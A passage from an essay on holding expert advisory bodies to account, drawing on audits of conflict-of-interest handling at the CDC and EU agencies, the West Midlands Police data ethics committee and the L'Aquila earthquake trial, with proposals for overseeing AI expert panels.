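Parliaments control budgets and can question ministers in public. In 2011 the European Parliament asked the EU's auditors to examine how EU agencies handled conflicts of interest. It also postponed approving the 2010 accounts of the medicines and food safety agencies, partly because it thought they managed conflicts badly, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012). But members of parliament seldom have time to read 60 declarations of interest, and a committee with a government majority may prefer not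 to investigate.

Auditors do have the time, and they can read personal files and unpublished minutes, but they usually can't order changes. Courts can annul a decision, as the EU's top court did in the D&A Pharma case, but only after someone sues.

An ombudsman investigates complaints from the public and can inspect documents, but can only recommend a remedy. In December 2011, in a case dating from 2008, the European Ombudsman criticised the food safety agency for not looking carefully enough at an employee's move to a company in its field. Journalists can compel very little disclosure beyond what freedom of information laws require, but they sometimes get results sooner. After press criticism, two of the agency's board members gave up their positions in an organisation funded mostly by the food industry.

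Most of these checks start only after something has gone wrong. A law that creates an expert body could therefore require an audit within two years, whether or not anyone has complained. Such an audit matters most for the UN panel, because the UN is immune from national courts and has no parliament of its own.

### An audit of 246 health advisers

The most detailed evidence on whether officials apply conflict-of-interest rules comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its 17 advisory committees, on subjects such as vaccines and tuberculosis, included 259 outside experts in 2007. These experts were special government employees and had to file confidential financial reports. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General examined the files of 246 of them in *CDC's Ethics Program for Special Government Employees on Federal Advisory Committees*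 (2009).

The CDC had certified 212 of the advisers' forms as complete, but the inspectors found at least one omission in 205 of them (97%). They also found that 136 of the 212 advisers (64%) had a potential conflict of interest that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve. Of all 246 advisers, 33 had taken part in a meeting without a current, certified form, and seven had voted on matters that their waivers barred them from.

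The 97% sounds worse than it is because it includes clerical faults, such as listing a paid job under outside positions but not under income. The more serious problem is that 167 forms left out relevant items that appeared elsewhere in the adviser's file, for example on a CV. The 64% refers to potential conflicts, and CDC staff may have noticed some of them without writing anything down. The inspectors did not examine whether any committee gave biased advice.

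CDC officials missed or mishandled some advisers' conflicts of interest. On one committee, seven of the 11 members worked for research institutions that might apply for CDC grants in the committee's field, and the CDC flagged none of them. Another adviser emailed that she probably owned more than $25,000 of shares in a company related to her committee's work. A holding of that size should have kept her out of work affecting the whole sector, but the CDC didn't confirm the amount and recorded that she had no conflict. All 18 waivers on file used general wording instead of naming the adviser's particular conflict.

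The CDC accepted all seven of the inspectors' recommendations and said it had begun or planned improvements, but it is hard to tell how well these worked. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Conflict-of-Interest Waivers Granted to HHS Employees in 2009* found that most of the waivers it reviewed across the department lacked the recommended documentation. However, the CDC audit came out only in December 2009, so waivers from that year provide little evidence about the reforms.

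The CDC also apparently learned little from an earlier audit of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of the same department. In 1994 the same inspectorate found that the NIH didn't review its advisers' forms for conflicts of interest. The NIH tightened its controls, but 13 years later the CDC had similar problems.

### Sealed envelopes at an EU agency

The European Court of Auditors examined the EU agencies for aviation safety, chemicals, food safety and medicines. Its staff compared the agencies' rules with international guidelines, read declarations and minutes, and followed particular cases. It concluded that none of the four agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately. It gave examples of faults in practice but no percentages, so readers can't tell how common each fault was.

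At the chemicals agency, the auditors found unreviewed staff declarations in sealed envelopes. When they opened the envelopes, they learned that a senior employee was renting an apartment to a company with many applications before the agency. Another had worked for a large company whose applications his unit was handling.

The medicines agency had better rules but didn't always enforce them. It decided that one expert's private interests ruled him out of a scientific committee, but he kept attending, and the European Commission reappointed him for three years. His updated declaration omitted the interests, contradicting his published CV. The aviation agency mostly lacked a conflict policy of its own.

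Some changes came quickly. The chemicals agency adopted a fuller policy in September 2011, while the auditors were still working. From April 2012, the European Medicines Agency had a procedure for experts who fail to declare an interest. The agency says it also began to publish every expert's declaration with a risk level and to restrict experts whose household members had direct interests. These were improvements, though the D&A Pharma case later showed their limits.

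None of the five AI bodies appears to have had a published audit of this kind. The EU panel is still too new for the lack of an audit to be a serious failing, but it would be an easy place to start because its declarations are public.

### How many declarations to check

Suppose six of the EU panel's 60 declarations are defective and an auditor checks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are sound is (54/60) × (53/59) × … × (35/41), or about 8%. The auditor therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one defective declaration, but that chance would be much lower with a smaller sample.

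| Declarations checked | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 30 | 99% |

If only one of the 60 declarations is defective, even a sample of 20 will miss it two times out of three. An auditor should therefore check all 60 and reserve sampling for much larger bodies like the medicines agency, which had some 3,800 experts at the time of the EU audit.

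The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a defective form. A form that omits a consulting fee looks the same as one from someone who never earned a fee. CDC reviewers took the forms at "face value" and had to check for omissions only against other papers in the same file. The inspectors also relied on the advisers' own papers, so they would have missed any interest that an adviser had left out of all of them.

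If all six defective forms conflict with a CV on file, an auditor who reads 20 of the 60 files has a 92% chance of finding a problem. If only three do, the chance falls to 71%. If none do, the auditor will find no problem even after reading all 60.

To check experts' declarations of interest, auditors need outside records, such as company registers, patent databases, grant lists and the funding notes in published papers. These won't reveal most consulting fees or a spouse's shares in a private start-up. Governments could uncover some of these interests by making AI developers list the researchers and laboratories they pay, as American law already requires of drug companies that pay doctors.

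### Whether police follow their advisers

Experts who declare no conflicts of interest are still of little use if the government ignores their advice. One of the few detailed studies of what happens to advice on publicly run AI systems concerns West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham. Since 2019, a data ethics committee has reviewed the tools built by the force's Data Analytics Lab, including some that forecast which offenders will commit serious crimes.

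*West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019) describes a committee that advises the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives. It meets in private every three months but publishes most of its papers. The committee can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or advise on whether to continue a project already in use. The chief constable decides what to do, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own.

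*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. Marion Oswald led the study and chairs the committee, and another of the researchers is a member. They disclosed this and had colleagues with no such link choose the interviewees from the committee and the lab. The study's praise for the committee still deserves some caution, but its criticisms are more convincing because they go against the researchers' interests.

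The committee changed some projects. A national model called Most Serious Violence was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. One police interviewee recalled offering the committee a 54% prediction and being told repeatedly that this wasn't good enough. That figure turned out to be much too high because of a coding error, and the police dropped the project, partly because of the committee's concerns. The lab also changed its model of reoffending by removing records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing.

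Other advice had less certain results. In November 2022 the committee expressed unease about a proposal that the reoffending model use data on people whom police suspected but had not charged. The committee and the police were still discussing it in June 2024.

The committee may also have missed a serious weakness in the same model. An evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 put its accuracy at 92% but its precision at only 38%, meaning that about 62 of every 100 people it flagged as likely to turn to high-harm crime did not. Accuracy stayed high because most offenders never turn to such crime and the model usually classified them correctly. Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the committee's minutes on the fall in precision. The first results of a rebuild in 2022 were much better.

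No public document systematically records whether West Midlands Police followed each of the ethics committee's recommendations. Members weren't sure, and one said there was a "tiny chance" that projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. The committee had no fixed procedure for reviewing a tool again once officers were using it. In March 2024, its chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

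Oswald and colleagues recommended a public record of how each piece of advice affected a project, fixed triggers for reviewing tools already in use, and an annual report. They also wanted the committee to give reasons for its recommendations, because the lab sometimes didn't understand the concern behind them. Their study describes the committee as of mid-2024, after 20 meetings, so it can't show whether the police have since adopted these proposals or the committee has changed how it works.

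### A duty to reply

A government could go further and require whoever receives expert advice to answer it in public by a fixed date. The EU's rules on alerts set a deadline for the AI Office but do not require it to give reasons.

The main argument for the duty is that it stops officials from rejecting advice by doing nothing. A chief constable who wants to use suspects' data would have to say so and give a reason, which a journalist or a court could then examine. Auditors could count how many recommendations the force had accepted and check later whether it kept its promises. The experts would also learn which of their proposals were impractical. One lab interviewee complained that the committee kept suggesting that the lab use data from outside the police, which it didn't have.

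The duty could also backfire. Officials who must answer every recommendation may ask for less advice, or choose advisers who won't make awkward recommendations. They may also send replies that resolve little, like the minister's answer in the Lords about the Mila contract. And a minister who has rejected advice in public may find it embarrassing to accept it a year later, when the evidence is stronger.

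People may also mistake a duty to reply for a power to approve. A police interviewee in the West Midlands complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no authority to give.

On balance the duty to reply is worth having, because silence often goes unnoticed, while people can at least see a vague reply. Sixty days would be enough for ordinary advice, since British departments already aim to answer parliamentary committees within about two months. Urgent warnings need a reply within two weeks. The reply should accept or reject each recommendation, give a reason, and set a date for anything the government promises to do. Officials could leave real secrets out of the public version. The law should also let a project go ahead while the experts wait for an answer, unless they have raised an urgent danger.

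### Should experts answer personally?

Italy tried to hold experts to account in a criminal court. On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila and killed more than 300 people. Six days earlier, a group of experts had met there to discuss recent small tremors in the area.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had said in a television interview that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were releasing energy. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting and it aired afterwards. According to the prosecution, 29 people who would otherwise have gone outside stayed at home on the night of the earthquake and died.

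In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reported that an appeals court cleared the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the national seismology institute. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

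Residents outside the appeals court shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself. Seismologists were relieved. Ian Main of the University of Edinburgh said in Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* that the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion".

Main's concern applies to AI too. An expert who fears prison for missing a danger has a reason to warn about every model, since few people go to court over a false alarm. Others would refuse to serve, and academics who sit on a panel for a few days a year are probably the least willing to risk a long trial. The L'Aquila scientists won their case, but it took about five years.

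Complete immunity would go too far. Experts should answer personally for things they know and control, such as hiding an interest, inventing a result or signing a test report they haven't read. Dismissal is the natural penalty, with prosecution for serious deceit. For an honest mistake, it should be enough for the body to publish a review of what went wrong and consider that review before reappointing anyone. The government should pay the legal costs of experts who acted in good faith.

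The case also shows the danger of letting an official speak for the experts. Suppose a panel reports that two weeks of tests found no serious fault in a benefits chatbot, and a minister announces that scientists have declared it safe. The panel should be free to publish its findings in its own words the same day and correct the minister. The minister should be held accountable for any reassurance that goes beyond what the panel wrote.

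### Warning signs

An auditor or journalist can count several signs of trouble without judging anyone's motives. Some, such as CAISSI's reported publishing ban and the UN panel's lack of visible dissent, have already appeared at AI bodies. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so a bad count is only a reason to start asking questions. A body that knows the list could also arrange a token recusal to look better. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

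| Warning sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late declarations | Members who attend a meeting without a current form that officials have checked (33 of 246 at the CDC) | The government appointed someone at short notice |
| No recusals | Recusals in a year, compared with declared interests that overlap with the agenda | The agenda didn't touch anyone's interests |
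| No recorded dissent | Reports and votes in a year without a single recorded objection | The questions were narrow and the evidence was strong |
| Unanswered advice | Recommendations without a public reply after 60 days | An election or a change of minister caused a delay |
| Unpublished tests | Tests that ended over six months ago with neither a published result nor a stated reason | The developer is still fixing a dangerous flaw |
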